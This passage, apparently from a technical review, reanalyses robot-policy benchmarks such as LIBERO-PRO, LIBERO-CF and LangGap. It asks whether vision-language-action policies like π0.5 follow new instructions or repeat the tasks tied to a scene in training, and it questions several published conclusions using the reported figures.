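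This shows that the new instruction now reaches the controller, that it names the object the simulator checks for, and that the arm can physically carry it out in most cases. With the original code, the same controller would have received the old instruction, fetched the old object and failed nearly every time. Running this controller before publication would probably have exposed the fault.

The check covers much less than a learned policy has to do. The controller has no cameras, so its success validates the test but does not show whether π0.5 failed at recognising the object, understanding its name, choosing it or grasping it.

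Other results narrow some of the gaps. RageVLA, the small policy that Singh and Kanjilal trained on rearranged demonstrations, works from camera images and completes 96% of the changed tasks on Object, so the images contain enough information to do those tasks. However, RageVLA learned to locate objects from the simulator's own labels, which π0.5 did not have. π0.5 itself succeeds in 98.6% of rollouts on the original Object tasks, so it can grasp those targets in their usual scenes. But a policy can infer the task from those scenes without the instruction, so this success does not show that π0.5 knows the objects' names.

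The case is even weaker outside the Object suite, because the scripted check wasn't run there and RageVLA does no better than π0.5 on the changed tasks of Goal (20%) and Spatial (51%). Some of those tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to habit.

### What can still be quoted

The central criticism of LIBERO still holds. A policy can score above 90% on it and handle new colours and phrasings, yet fail most of the time when objects are swapped or the instruction specifies a different task. The evidence for swaps comes from tests that the fault did not affect, and the evidence for task changes comes from the corrected runs. Replay of a fixed path is not a general explanation, given how π0.5 responds to small displacements.

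The original scores for task changes, including the zeros for OpenVLA and π0, should no longer be quoted as evidence of how well models follow instructions. These two models' scores with the correct instructions are unknown and could still be low. The original scores for wording changes are equally uninformative. The displacement thresholds are usable if they are given in centimetres and the decline in performance is described as gradual.

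LIBERO-PRO's overall score is a poor summary even with the instructions repaired, because it averages nuisance and counterfactual conditions together. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on the leaderboard but completed no rollouts under swaps or task changes.

*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) still uses the old figures. It compares its policy with π0.5 on task changes and reports 1% or 2% for π0.5 in every suite. Its own policy scores 58% on Spatial and 47% on Object, from 100 rollouts each. Against the corrected figures for π0.5, its lead on Object is still 36 points, but its lead on Spatial shrinks from 57 points to 5, and a 5-point lead could easily be chance.

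## New instructions in familiar scenes: LIBERO-CF and LangGap

LIBERO-PRO, with its instructions repaired, shows that π0.5 usually fails when asked to do a new task in a familiar scene. But a success rate doesn't show whether the arm did the usual task, dropped the new object halfway or hovered over the table. Two benchmarks from early 2026, both starting from LIBERO's own scenes, give more detail. LIBERO-CF checks every rollout against both the usual task and the new one, and LangGap changes one element of the instruction at a time.

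### Checking each rollout against two tasks

A scene usually allows many tasks, but the demonstrations cover only a few of them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call it a *counterfactual failure* when a policy is instructed to do one of the neglected tasks and carries out a well-practised one instead. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, contains 50 neglected tasks in four suites, and each policy attempts every task 50 times.

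| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | an object that was only background in training |
| CF-Object | 10 | a different object from the usual one |
| CF-Long | 10 | several steps, with new targets |
| CF-OOD | 15 | an object that never appeared in fine-tuning |

("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) LIBERO's Goal suite has no counterpart here because its ten trained tasks all share one scene, so there would be no single usual task to compare with.

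The *grounding rate* is the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the instructed object, whether or not the robot completes the task. The success rate is the share in which the robot completes it. Fang and colleagues compute both rates for the instructed task (which they call *faithful*) and for the task paired with that scene in training (*biased*).

The faithful and biased rates can add up to more than 100% because they are counted separately. A rollout counts toward both if the gripper brushes against the usual bowl and then picks up the requested box, and toward neither if it touches nothing. On CF-Long, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 51.6% of rollouts and the usual object in 58.4%. These add up to 110%, so it must have touched both in at least 10% of rollouts. That can easily happen in a task with several steps, especially if the old and new instructions share an object.

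Reporting both rates avoids much of the problem with the image experiments' shape-to-texture ratio, which didn't show how often a classifier gave neither answer. But the number of rollouts in which the policy touched both objects is unknown. Without it, the averages for π0.5 could come from a policy that touched neither object in only a few rollouts or from one that touched neither in about a third of them.

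### How often the usual task wins

The table gives results in per cent for π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters. The averages weight the four suites equally.

| Policy and suite | Touched instructed object | Touched usual object | Completed instructed task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, CF-Spatial | 39.3 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 56.9 |
| π0.5, CF-Long | 51.6 | 58.4 | 15.8 | 50.4 |
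| π0.5, average of all four | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA, CF-Spatial | 22.1 | 72.1 | 3.2 | 58.9 |
| X-VLA, CF-Object | 1.4 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| X-VLA, CF-Long | 98.2 | 23.3 | 47.6 | 9.1 |
| X-VLA, CF-OOD | 27.3 | 58.4 | 4.4 | 38.8 |
| X-VLA, average of all four | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

On average, π0.5 touched the usual object about twice as often as the instructed one, and it completed the usual task more than four times as often as the instructed task. This is much better evidence of a habit than a low success rate alone, because a policy that simply couldn't interpret an unfamiliar instruction might wander or stop. In most rollouts, π0.5 instead completed the task that training had tied to the scene.

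The averages combine very different results. X-VLA touched the instructed object in nearly every CF-Long rollout but almost never in CF-Object. Without CF-Long, its average faithful grounding would drop from 37% to 17%. Fang and colleagues attribute the differences between policies to architecture, training and how a policy represents actions, but differences this large within one policy must come from the tasks.

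Policies also differ on the same suite. On CF-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in 6.8% of rollouts, π0.5 in 39.3% and π0 in 70.9%. All three average above 94% on the original LIBERO tasks, so their ordinary scores don't show this spread. π0.5 did worse than π0 despite being newer and having broader pretraining.

After touching the usual object, π0.5 completed the usual task about 93% of the time (60.9 divided by 65.6). After touching the instructed object, it completed the instructed task only about 43% of the time. At that rate, it would have completed only about 28% of the new tasks even if it had reached the instructed object as often as it reached the usual one. Much of the deficit in success therefore arises after the gripper has reached the right object. Contact is a loose measure, and some of the touches were probably accidental, so 43% may understate the robot's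 skill. Still, the 13.2% success rate is not the share of rollouts in which π0.5 "chose" the instructed goal, because it reflects both failures to reach the instructed object and failures to complete the task after reaching it.

### A strong habit or a weak instruction

Fang and colleagues describe the failure with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, camera images $o$ and an instruction $\ell$,

$$P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o).$$

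The first factor is the probability of the action in this scene regardless of the instruction. Training on one task per scene concentrates this probability on the usual action. The second factor measures how well the instruction fits the action. They think the second factor has so little influence in practice that $P(a \mid o, \ell) \approx P(a \mid o)$, so the policy acts much as it would without an instruction.

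The first formula holds for any probability distribution, so only the approximation can be wrong, and it seems too strong for π0.5. Suppose that, out of habit, a robot would lift a bowl 95% of the time and a mug 5% of the time, and that the sentence "lift the mug" is ten times as probable given lifting the mug as given lifting the bowl. The odds of bowl to mug are then 95 to 50, so the instruction raises the mug's chances from 5% to about 34%, but the robot still does the wrong thing in most rollouts. A low faithful rate can therefore come from a strong habit even when the policy responds a good deal to the instruction.

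Maps of where the gripper closed suggest something like this for π0.5. Fang and colleagues recorded grasp positions across 50 rollouts on pick-and-place tasks from CF-Spatial, with three kinds of instruction. With the usual instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With an empty instruction, most were still there. With a counterfactual instruction, some grasps fell near the instructed object and others near the usual one. This split would not happen if the policy ignored language.

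In all three conditions, the usual object stood in its usual place, so neither the maps nor, in general, the biased scores can be used to tell whether a robot is drawn to the bowl or to the spot where the bowl stands. Telling these apart would require swapping the objects' positions, as in the toy case with the bowl and the mug.

### Taking the usual object away

If the usual object draws the arm, removing it should help the policies follow the instruction. Fang and colleagues made a second version of CF-Spatial without the usual objects and gave the policies the same counterfactual instructions. The figures are again percentages of rollouts.

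| Policy | Touched instructed object: usual object present | Usual object removed | Completed instructed task: usual object present | Usual object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

Each policy improved on both measures, and average success doubled. The test also partly checks competence, much as Geirhos and colleagues did by using only images that their networks could already classify. With the usual object removed, π0 reached the instructed object in 92.7% of rollouts, so an inability to reach it probably doesn't explain most of its earlier misses.

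OpenVLA-OFT did worse on the same check, still missing the instructed object in about two thirds of rollouts with no rival object in the scene. It may not have recognised the object or its name. Removing the usual object also doesn't remove a habit of reaching for its place, so OpenVLA-OFT may have reached there, as the policy in the LIBERO-PRO probe did when the salad dressing was gone.

The reason removal helps is less clear. Fang and colleagues conclude that the usual object biases the policies, and that without it their behaviour follows language more faithfully. But removing an object may also make the scene easier for other reasons. The object may have been in the gripper's way. If the instruction asks for one of two identical bowls, removing the other means the policy no longer has to tell them apart. And a robot that ignores the instruction and reaches for whatever looks easiest to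 grasp will pick the instructed object more often when there are fewer objects.

One figure hints that the scene did become easier. With the usual object present, π0.5 completed the task in about 62% of the rollouts in which it touched the instructed object. With the usual object removed, this rose to 79%. A change in which object the arm goes for wouldn't by itself improve what happens after contact. (It could do so indirectly, if some of the earlier contacts were accidental touches on the way to the usual object.)

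Removing an unrelated object of similar size would show how much a less crowded scene helps by itself, but Fang and colleagues report no such run. A second control would give the policy an empty instruction, or one naming a third object, in the cleared scene. If the arm still went to the originally instructed object, the improvement would have little to do with language. Without these controls, the removal test is good evidence that the usual object competes with the instructed one, but weaker evidence that the policy follows the instruction once the usual object is gone.

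### Identical cans and identical cups

Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, using a version pretrained on a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. For each scene, they fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two other tasks, so the instructions for those two were rare in training but not absent. The exception was a scene with two unseen objects, where they gave no demonstrations of the other two tasks. They then ran 10 trials per instruction, with the objects in random positions. The table combines the two less-trained instructions in each scene, so each row covers 20 trials.

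| Scene, with the usual task | Went for the instructed outcome | Went for the usual outcome | Other | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drink cans; pick up the Coke | 19 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Tape, mustard, Pringles; pick up the tape | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Three identical cups; pick up the middle one | 5 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Three identical corn cans; pick up the one on the table | 13 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
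| A cup with three destinations; stack it | 17 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Apple and banana; apple on the tray, then banana | 8 | 12 | 0 | 7 |

The drink cans have the same shape and differ only in appearance, so lifting a Sprite takes the same movement as lifting a Coke. Failures in this scene are therefore unlikely to come from undemonstrated movements. The scene also provides hardly any evidence of habit, since the arm went for the wrong can only once in 20 trials. One trial is too little to support Fang and colleagues' claim that the scene is a sign that visual habits can interfere with simple object recognition. In the other seven failures, the arm went for the right can but failed to pick it up. It also failed on two of ten attempts at the Coke.

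The cups gave a very different result. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot went to the middle one, its target in training, in 15 of 20 trials and picked it up each time. The cups are identical, so an unfamiliar shape or grasp can't explain the errors. Nor can confusion between the words "left" and "right", because the robot never went to the left cup when asked for the right one, or the reverse.

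The cup results don't show whether the robot could use the words "left" and "right" at all. A robot that understood only the word "cup" would behave the same way, because nothing else in the instruction would steer it away from the middle cup. The contrast with the drink cans makes this explanation more plausible. The amount of training was the same in both scenes, with 20 demonstrations for one object and one for each of the others, yet the errors rose from 1 in 20 with the cans, which the instruction identified by name, to 15 in 20 with the cups, which it identified by position. The same imbalance in training can therefore produce habits of different strengths, and its effect may depend on how well the policy already handles the kind of phrase needed to override the habit.

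Going for a wrong object is evidence of a habit only if training favoured that object. With the corn cans, the arm went for the wrong can in seven of 20 trials, but never for the usual can on the table. It confused the can on the plate with the can in the bowl. Fang and colleagues count this scene as further evidence of a visual habit, although their trial-by-trial breakdown points to trouble with spatial language instead. They give grounding rates of 60% and 40% for these two instructions, but the breakdown shows that those are the completion rates. The arm went for the right can in 8 and 5 of 10 trials. They also count four of the five failures with a Rubik's cube, which had not appeared in fine-tuning, as counterfactual failures. In three of those four, the arm picked up a basketball, which was equally new, and only one ended at the usual cup.

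The task with the apple and the banana is perhaps the clearest case of a habit. When the instruction was only to put the apple on the tray, the robot did so and then added the banana in 8 of 10 trials. It had shown that it could recognise and move the apple, so it only had to stop afterwards. When asked to place the banana first, it used the old order in 4 of 10 trials. The robot had seen only one demonstration that ended with the apple, so it had almost never practised stopping at that point. Even if that explains why it added the banana, continuing a learned sequence regardless of the instruction is the habit in question.

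With only 10 trials per instruction, smaller differences are weak evidence. Fang and colleagues also had the robot pour one of the drinks into a cup. It used the wrong drink in 5 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 when it only had to pick one up. They suggest that habits compound over longer tasks, but the difference could easily be chance.

### One element of the sentence at a time

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) test which parts of an instruction a policy fails to follow. They listed what a robot could feasibly do in LIBERO scenes, then wrote new instructions that change the object to pick up, its destination, the description of its location, or the action itself, such as opening a drawer instead of moving a bowl. Each new task starts from the same state as the original, so only the instruction differs. They checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp the object and reach the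 destination, and that the simulator could detect success.

This produced 59 new tasks, which Hou and Zhao tested together with the 40 original ones, at 20 rollouts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% for a new object, 0% for a new destination, 11.0% for a new spatial description and 31.7% for a drawer action. They conclude that π0.5 ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction.

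Splitting the same results by suite puts that conclusion in doubt.

| Element changed | Spatial scenes | Object scenes | Goal scene | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 3 of 160 (1.9%) | 166 of 440 (37.7%) | 54 of 160 (33.8%) | 29.3% |
| Destination | 0 of 240 | none tested | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Spatial description | 11 of 100 | none tested | none tested | 11.0% |
| Drawer action | 19 of 60 | none tested | none tested | 31.7% |

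Twelve of the thirteen destination tasks are in the Spatial scenes, where π0.5 did almost as badly with a new object (1.9% success) as with a new destination (0%). Its overall 29.3% success rate with new objects comes almost entirely from the other two suites, where Hou and Zhao tested only one destination task in total. So the apparent gap between new objects and new destinations is largely due to differences between the suites. π0.5 also did worse with a new destination than with new objects in the Goal scene, but that comparison rests on a single destination task.

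The other two averages also rest on few tasks. Nine of the 11 successes with spatial descriptions came from one of the five tasks, and success on the three drawer tasks ranged from 0% to 65%. More rollouts per task would not reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes from which tasks happened to be included.

Hou and Zhao also ran other policies, including π0, which succeeded in 8.6% of rollouts on the new tasks. They take such differences between policies as a sign that architecture affects language understanding. But their π0 completed only 48.3% of the original tasks, while Fang and colleagues measured 94.2% for π0 on the same four suites. A policy that fails half of its practised tasks will fail most new ones for reasons unrelated to language, so the low score may reflect their trained copy of π0 more than its architecture.

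The choice of tasks matters just as much when comparing benchmarks. LIBERO-PRO and LangGap both give a fine-tuned π0.5 a new task in a LIBERO scene. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 succeeded on these tasks in 53.0% of rollouts in the corrected LIBERO-PRO runs by Chen, Hou and colleagues, but in only 5.9% in LangGap. On the Object suite the order reverses, with 11.0% in LIBERO-PRO and 37.7% in LangGap. How often π0.5 follows new instructions evidently depends on which instructions are tested.

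### What a policy blind to language would score

Hou and Zhao argue that their design forces a policy to use language. If a scene has $k$ tasks that all begin in the same state, they say, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most $1/k$ of attempts. The reasoning is sound under certain conditions. Let $q_i$ be the probability that such a policy does task $i$. It has the same probabilities whatever the instruction, so if the tasks come up equally often, its success rate is

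$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \le \frac{1}{k},$$

provided that one rollout can complete only one of the tasks, since the $q_i$ then add up to at most 1.

The bound covers all $k$ tasks, including the original one, so it does not apply to the 21.4%, which covers only the new tasks. A policy that always does the scene's usual task scores 0% on the new tasks. A blind policy that always did one particular new task would score $1/(k-1)$ on them, which is more than $1/k$. A blind policy's score on the new tasks therefore depends on what it does by default, and should be close to zero if it was trained on the usual task.

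The bound is also less strict over the whole benchmark than it sounds. The original tasks take place in 30 distinguishable scenes: ten each for Spatial and Object, nine for Long, where two tasks share a scene, and one for Goal. A policy that ignored language and did one task perfectly in each scene would pass 30 of the 99 tasks, about 30%. π0.5 scored 50.7% overall. The ten Long tasks have no new counterparts, so a policy can still pass nine of them from the scene alone, although Hou and Zhao describe the design as eliminating visual shortcuts completely.

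The same reasoning is more useful when applied to the sum of a policy's success rates over all the tasks in a scene. For a blind policy, this sum can't exceed 1. In the Object scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of rollouts on the original tasks and 37.7% on the new ones. With an average of 2.2 new tasks per scene, the sum is $1.00 + 2.2 \times 0.377 \approx 1.83$. In the Spatial scenes, it succeeded in 97.0% on the original tasks and 5.9% on the new ones. With an average of 2.8 new tasks per scene, the sum is about 1.14. A policy that followed every instruction would reach 3.2 in the Object scenes and 3.8 in the Spatial ones. Both of π0.5's sums are above 1, so its behavior does depend on the instruction, clearly in the Object scenes and slightly in the Spatial ones.

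The proviso about one task per rollout matters because LIBERO's simulator stops a rollout once the instructed goal is true. In LIBERO, the robot told to place only the apple would have passed every trial where it went on to add the banana. If a benchmark uses part of a habitual task as a "new" task, a robot can pass by following its habit. Evaluators can account for this by running the policy with the usual instruction, letting it finish, and counting how often the new goal comes true anyway. The crude program in CoinRun provides the same kind of baseline.

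Behaving differently for different sentences is also a modest achievement, because a policy could do it with a lookup table from sentences to movements. In the Object scenes, most of the other groceries on the floor are targets of their own tasks elsewhere in the suite, so an instruction that is new to one scene may be familiar from another. Some of the 37.7% may come from a familiar sentence triggering a familiar reach that happens to end near the right object. Hou and Zhao attribute successes on new objects to instructions that match training patterns.

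### Movements that nobody demonstrated

A new instruction often requires a new movement as well, and LangGap records only whether the policy succeeds. A failure could therefore mean that the policy pursued the wrong goal or that it couldn't carry out the instructed one.

Among LIBERO's original tasks, one is to open the middle drawer and another begins with opening the top drawer, both in the Goal scene. No task involves opening the bottom drawer. In the Spatial scenes, where the usual task is to move a bowl, π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 rollouts, the top drawer in 6 and the bottom drawer in none. This order matches how much the policy had practised opening each drawer. It seems more likely that an instruction can trigger a movement practised in another scene, and that the policy had no such movement for the bottom drawer, than that it followed the word "middle" but ignored the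 word "bottom".

Practice would also explain the difference between suites. Success is 1.9% in the Spatial scenes, where the new objects are a small dish and a box of cookies that serve as scenery in the original tasks. It is 37.7% in the Object scenes, where the new objects are mostly groceries that the robot has learned to grasp in other arrangements. But a stronger habit in the Spatial scenes would produce the same difference, and LangGap has no measure of contact that could distinguish the two explanations.

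LIBERO-CF's results suggest that both contribute. On CF-Spatial, where instructions also name objects that were previously scenery, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 39.3% of rollouts, far more than LangGap's success rate on new objects would suggest. It touched the usual object even more often. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a success rate can miss many rollouts in which the robot touches the instructed object without completing the task.

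The score of zero for new destinations needs the same caution. Hou and Zhao conclude from it that π0.5 never redirects an object to another place. A lack of relevant words or skills doesn't obviously explain the score, because the Goal suite includes putting a bowl on the stove, and π0.5 completes 97% of that suite's original tasks. But it had never carried a bowl to the stove in a Spatial scene. A robot would score zero whether it put the bowl on the usual plate or headed for the stove and dropped the bowl beside it. Additional training does little to show which of these happened. Fine-tuning on 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which shows that the robot can learn the movement but doesn't show that it had the skill before.

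In the real-robot scene with three destinations, π0.5 was told to put the cup on the plate or in the basket when the usual task was to stack it. It went for the instructed destination in 17 of 20 trials but completed the task in 4. Judged by success alone, it would seem to have ignored the destination most of the time. The result does not carry over directly to LangGap, because π0.5 had seen one demonstration of each destination here and the policy in LangGap had not. But a record of where the bowl ended up in LangGap's 260 failed rollouts would show whether π0.5 kept putting it in the usual place.

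## Wrong, empty and reworded instructions: how much success depends on language

LIBERO-CF and LangGap test what a policy does when someone requests a new task. Experimenters can also measure how much a policy's success on the old tasks depends on the instruction. They keep the scene and the success check the same, but replace the instruction with another task's instruction, with nonsense or with nothing. A high success rate is a bad sign, because it means the policy did the task without a usable instruction.

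### Another task's instruction

In the wrong-instruction probe of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, the policy starts in the scene of one LIBERO task but receives the training instruction of another task from the same suite. The simulator still checks the original task's goal. The *language share* is the fraction of the policy's success that disappears:

$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with correct instruction} - \text{success with wrong instruction}}{\text{success with correct instruction}}$$

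On Spatial, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.8% of rollouts with the correct instruction and 74.4% with a wrong one. Its language share there, the fraction of its success that depends on the correct instruction, is (96.8 − 74.4) / 96.8, or about 23%.

The table shows success rates with the correct and the wrong instruction, and the language share, all in per cent. "Base OpenVLA" is the original model without the improved fine-tuning recipe.

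| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | Base OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8, 74.4, share 23 | 85.6, 2.4, share 97 | 98.8, 72.4, share 27 |
| Object | 98.0, 96.4, share 2 | 87.6, 1.2, share 99 | 98.0, 32.0, share 67 |
| Goal | 100.0, 0.0, share 100 | 76.0, 0.0, share 100 | 97.2, 0.0, share 100 |
| Long | 95.0, 87.0, share 8 | 55.0, 0.0, share 100 | 95.0, 58.0, share 39 |

On Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, all three policies' success rates fall to zero. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well with the wrong object's name as with the right one, while base OpenVLA almost never succeeds with the wrong name. The two policies have the same backbone and learned from the same demonstrations, although OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and the arm's position. The same demonstrations therefore produced one policy that relies on the scene and another that relies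 on the instruction. In the toy case with the bowl and the mug, several rules fitted the data equally well, and these two policies seem to have learned different rules.

The paper concludes that "VLAs ignore language" can be true of a trained model on one suite and false of the same model on another. Its OpenVLA-OFT figures do not fully support this, because they come from four copies of the model, each fine-tuned on a single suite. The copy for Object was never fine-tuned on a scene that required the instruction. The π0.5 figures are better evidence because all four come from a single trained model.

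Even π0.5's shares are averages over very different tasks. On individual Object tasks, its share ranged from 0% to 100%, with only 10 rollouts per task. A share of 67% may therefore mean that π0.5 depends on the instruction in some scenes and not in others, rather than giving it two thirds of the weight in every scene.

### When nobody could follow the wrong instruction

A wrong instruction is a real alternative to the scene's usual task only if the robot could carry it out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses LIBERO's task files to check whether every object in the wrong task's goal is present in the scene. All the objects are present for every pair on Spatial and Goal, for six of the ten pairs on Object, and for none of the pairs on Long.

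On Object, the contrast between the two OpenVLA policies remains when only the six executable pairs are counted. Under the wrong instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 96.0% of rollouts, a language share of 1%, and base OpenVLA succeeds in 2.0%, a language share of 98%. OpenVLA-OFT fetches the usual object even when the instruction names a different object that is available.

On Long, however, OpenVLA-OFT's 87.0% shows that it completes the scene's task when the instruction describes things that are not in the scene. This is still evidence that it doesn't need the instruction, but not that it followed a habit instead of a competing goal.

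The check is also too lenient for Spatial. Every Spatial task has the same goal, a bowl on the plate, so every pair passes automatically. The sentences differ in where they say the bowl is, and a sentence from another layout may describe a spot with no bowl. A robot that then takes the usual bowl has made a reasonable guess, so the 23% and 27% shares on Spatial are weaker evidence of a habit than OpenVLA-OFT's 1% on Object.

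### Depending on the sentence without following it

A low share shows fairly directly that a policy can succeed without the instruction, but a high share is harder to interpret because the probe records only that the policy did not complete the old task. Base OpenVLA may have fetched the newly named object, gone somewhere else or stopped moving.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, gave six policies new requests in five scenes from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. The new requests barely affected OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller policies, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, which still went to the location from the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most rollouts, π0.5 changed course, but they went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, not to where it stood now.

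If such a robot is told to fetch the milk in the soup scene, it reaches for the spot where the milk stood in the milk scene and closes its gripper on whatever is there. Its language share is 100% because it doesn't complete the soup task, but it doesn't fetch the milk either. The robot uses the instruction only to look up a memorized movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this an *instruction shortcut*, as opposed to a *scene shortcut*, where the robot does the scene's usual task whatever the instruction.

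The share can also overstate how much a policy needs the instruction, because a fluent wrong sentence can send the arm away from an object it would otherwise have picked up. Removing the instruction avoids this. Fang and colleagues found that, without language, average success rates were 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for π0. Success rates in the wrong-instruction probe, averaged over the four suites, were somewhat lower, at 64% for OpenVLA-OFT and 41% for π0.5. The two sets of runs used different set-ups, but the lower rates are consistent with wrong sentences sometimes misdirecting the arm.

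On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the newly instructed object most often, followed by π0.5 and then OpenVLA-OFT. Without language, the order reversed and OpenVLA-OFT performed best. Three policies are too few to establish a general relationship, but this pattern supports treating both tests as measures of how much a policy relies on the scene.

### What the robot does without an instruction

If success falls when the instruction is removed, the success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot stood still, tried and failed, or completed a different task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, separated these outcomes in the Goal scene, where all ten tasks are possible. They tested six *checkpoints*, or saved versions of trained models, on the same 200 starting states with the same random seeds, changing only the instruction.

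After every step, the simulator checked the goals of all ten tasks, not just the one that belonged to the starting state. Jang and colleagues counted a rollout as a *non-start* only if the robot completed none of the tasks, its gripper touched nothing and its arm moved less than 5 cm from its starting position.

No checkpoint had any non-starts when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which each checkpoint still completed a task. The "matching task" is the one whose file supplied the starting state, and an ordinary evaluation would check only that task.

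| Checkpoint | Matching task, correct instruction | Matching task, empty instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Any task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 9.0 | 94.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5 | 6.5 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 5.0 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7, official | 96.0 | 3.0 | 43.5 | 49.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 2.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

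Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate dropped from 96% to 9%, but it still completed some task in 94% of rollouts, most often by putting the bowl on the plate. An ordinary evaluation would report only the drop. The 9% is what such a habit would produce. Each of the ten tasks supplies a tenth of the starting states, so a robot that chooses a task regardless of the starting state will match the intended task about one time in ten, and a tenth of 94% is 9.4%. The same calculation gives 6.3% for the fine-tuned GR00T, close to the measured 6.5%.

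The robot's default task depended on the checkpoint. π0.5, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 mostly put the bowl on the plate, the official GR00T put it on the cabinet, and the fine-tuned GR00T favoured putting the wine bottle on the rack or turning on the stove. All of them started from the same 200 scenes, so the scene alone cannot explain the preference. When Jang and colleagues reran the two GR00T checkpoints from the same states with new random noise, the outcome was the same in only 47% to 65% of cases, so the preference was not fixed either.

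They also state that the form of the meaningless input doesn't change a checkpoint's most frequent task. Their counts mostly support this, but when the instruction was "do something", Evo-1 put the bowl on the stove in 42 rollouts and on the plate in 41. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 rollouts with an empty instruction and 70 with "xxx", so a nonsense instruction may not be a neutral substitute for no instruction. An empty string may not be equivalent to no instruction either, because one software framework for running GR00T replaces it with "Perform the task." before the model receives it.

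SmolVLA is the exception in the table. It completed almost nothing without an instruction, but it moved in every rollout and touched the stove first in 198 of 200. Since it is also the weakest policy with correct instructions, it may have been attempting a default task that it couldn't finish.

### Which task, and whether to act

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints the instruction for a different task in the Goal scene. The checkpoints completed the newly named task in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts, almost exactly their usual success rates. Xie and Alanwar found the same for OpenVLA-OFT, at 97%. This explains why policies score zero on Goal in the wrong-instruction probe, since they perform the newly named task instead of the original one.

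These high figures do not conflict with the poor results on LIBERO-CF and LangGap. On Goal, the policy has practised the other task's instruction in the same scene, and no habit tied to that scene competes with it. The result shows that the instruction selects among practised tasks, but not what happens when an instruction has to overcome a habit.

Jang and colleagues then tried instructions that no robot could carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither GR00T checkpoint ever held still. Instead, they completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts. Instructions that named objects missing from the scene, tested only on the fine-tuned GR00T, led to a completed task in 63.5% of rollouts. The instruction thus determined which task the robot did, but the robot acted whether or not it could follow the instruction.

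As with the missing salad dressing, the likely reason is that the demonstrations contain no example of waiting. Some data sets even leave out the moments when the arm is at rest. Failing to wait is hazardous if a speech recogniser drops a sentence or picks up a stray remark, but it is weak evidence that the policy ignores language.

Further training supports this explanation. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T again, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and pairing that text with holding still. In 1,800 rollouts where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", the new versions never completed a task and touched nothing in at least 98% of rollouts, though two of the three versions still let the arm drift by more than 5 cm in many of them. But when the instruction named an absent object, the new versions completed some other task in 66% to 70% of rollouts,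 about as often as without the extra training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but they hadn't learned to check whether a task is possible.

With "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, all six checkpoints still moved. The added sentence changed which task they did, and SmolVLA's success with correct instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. A person would read the sentence as a condition, but for these policies it was just more text that affected which movement they made.

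One measurement suggests that the instruction matters most early in a rollout. Jang and colleagues compared the movements that the fine-tuned GR00T produced from the same camera images under the ten different instructions. At the start of a rollout, random noise could explain the difference in 11.1% of the pairs of movements. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched something, it could explain the difference in 94.6%. Once the arm has an object, the scene may largely determine what it does next, in which case a late change to the instruction would have little effect. The comparison covers only one checkpoint.

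### Instructions that contradict the scene

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ICBench, a benchmark of impossible instructions that stay close to the originals. It changes a few words in the instructions for 30 tasks from Spatial, Object and Goal, leaves the scene unchanged, and runs each variant 50 times on π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

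| What changes | Original | Contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute of the object | pick up the black bowl | pick up the white bowl |
| Attribute of the destination | place it on the plate | place it on the black plate |
| Both attributes | put black bowl on the plate | put white bowl on black plate |
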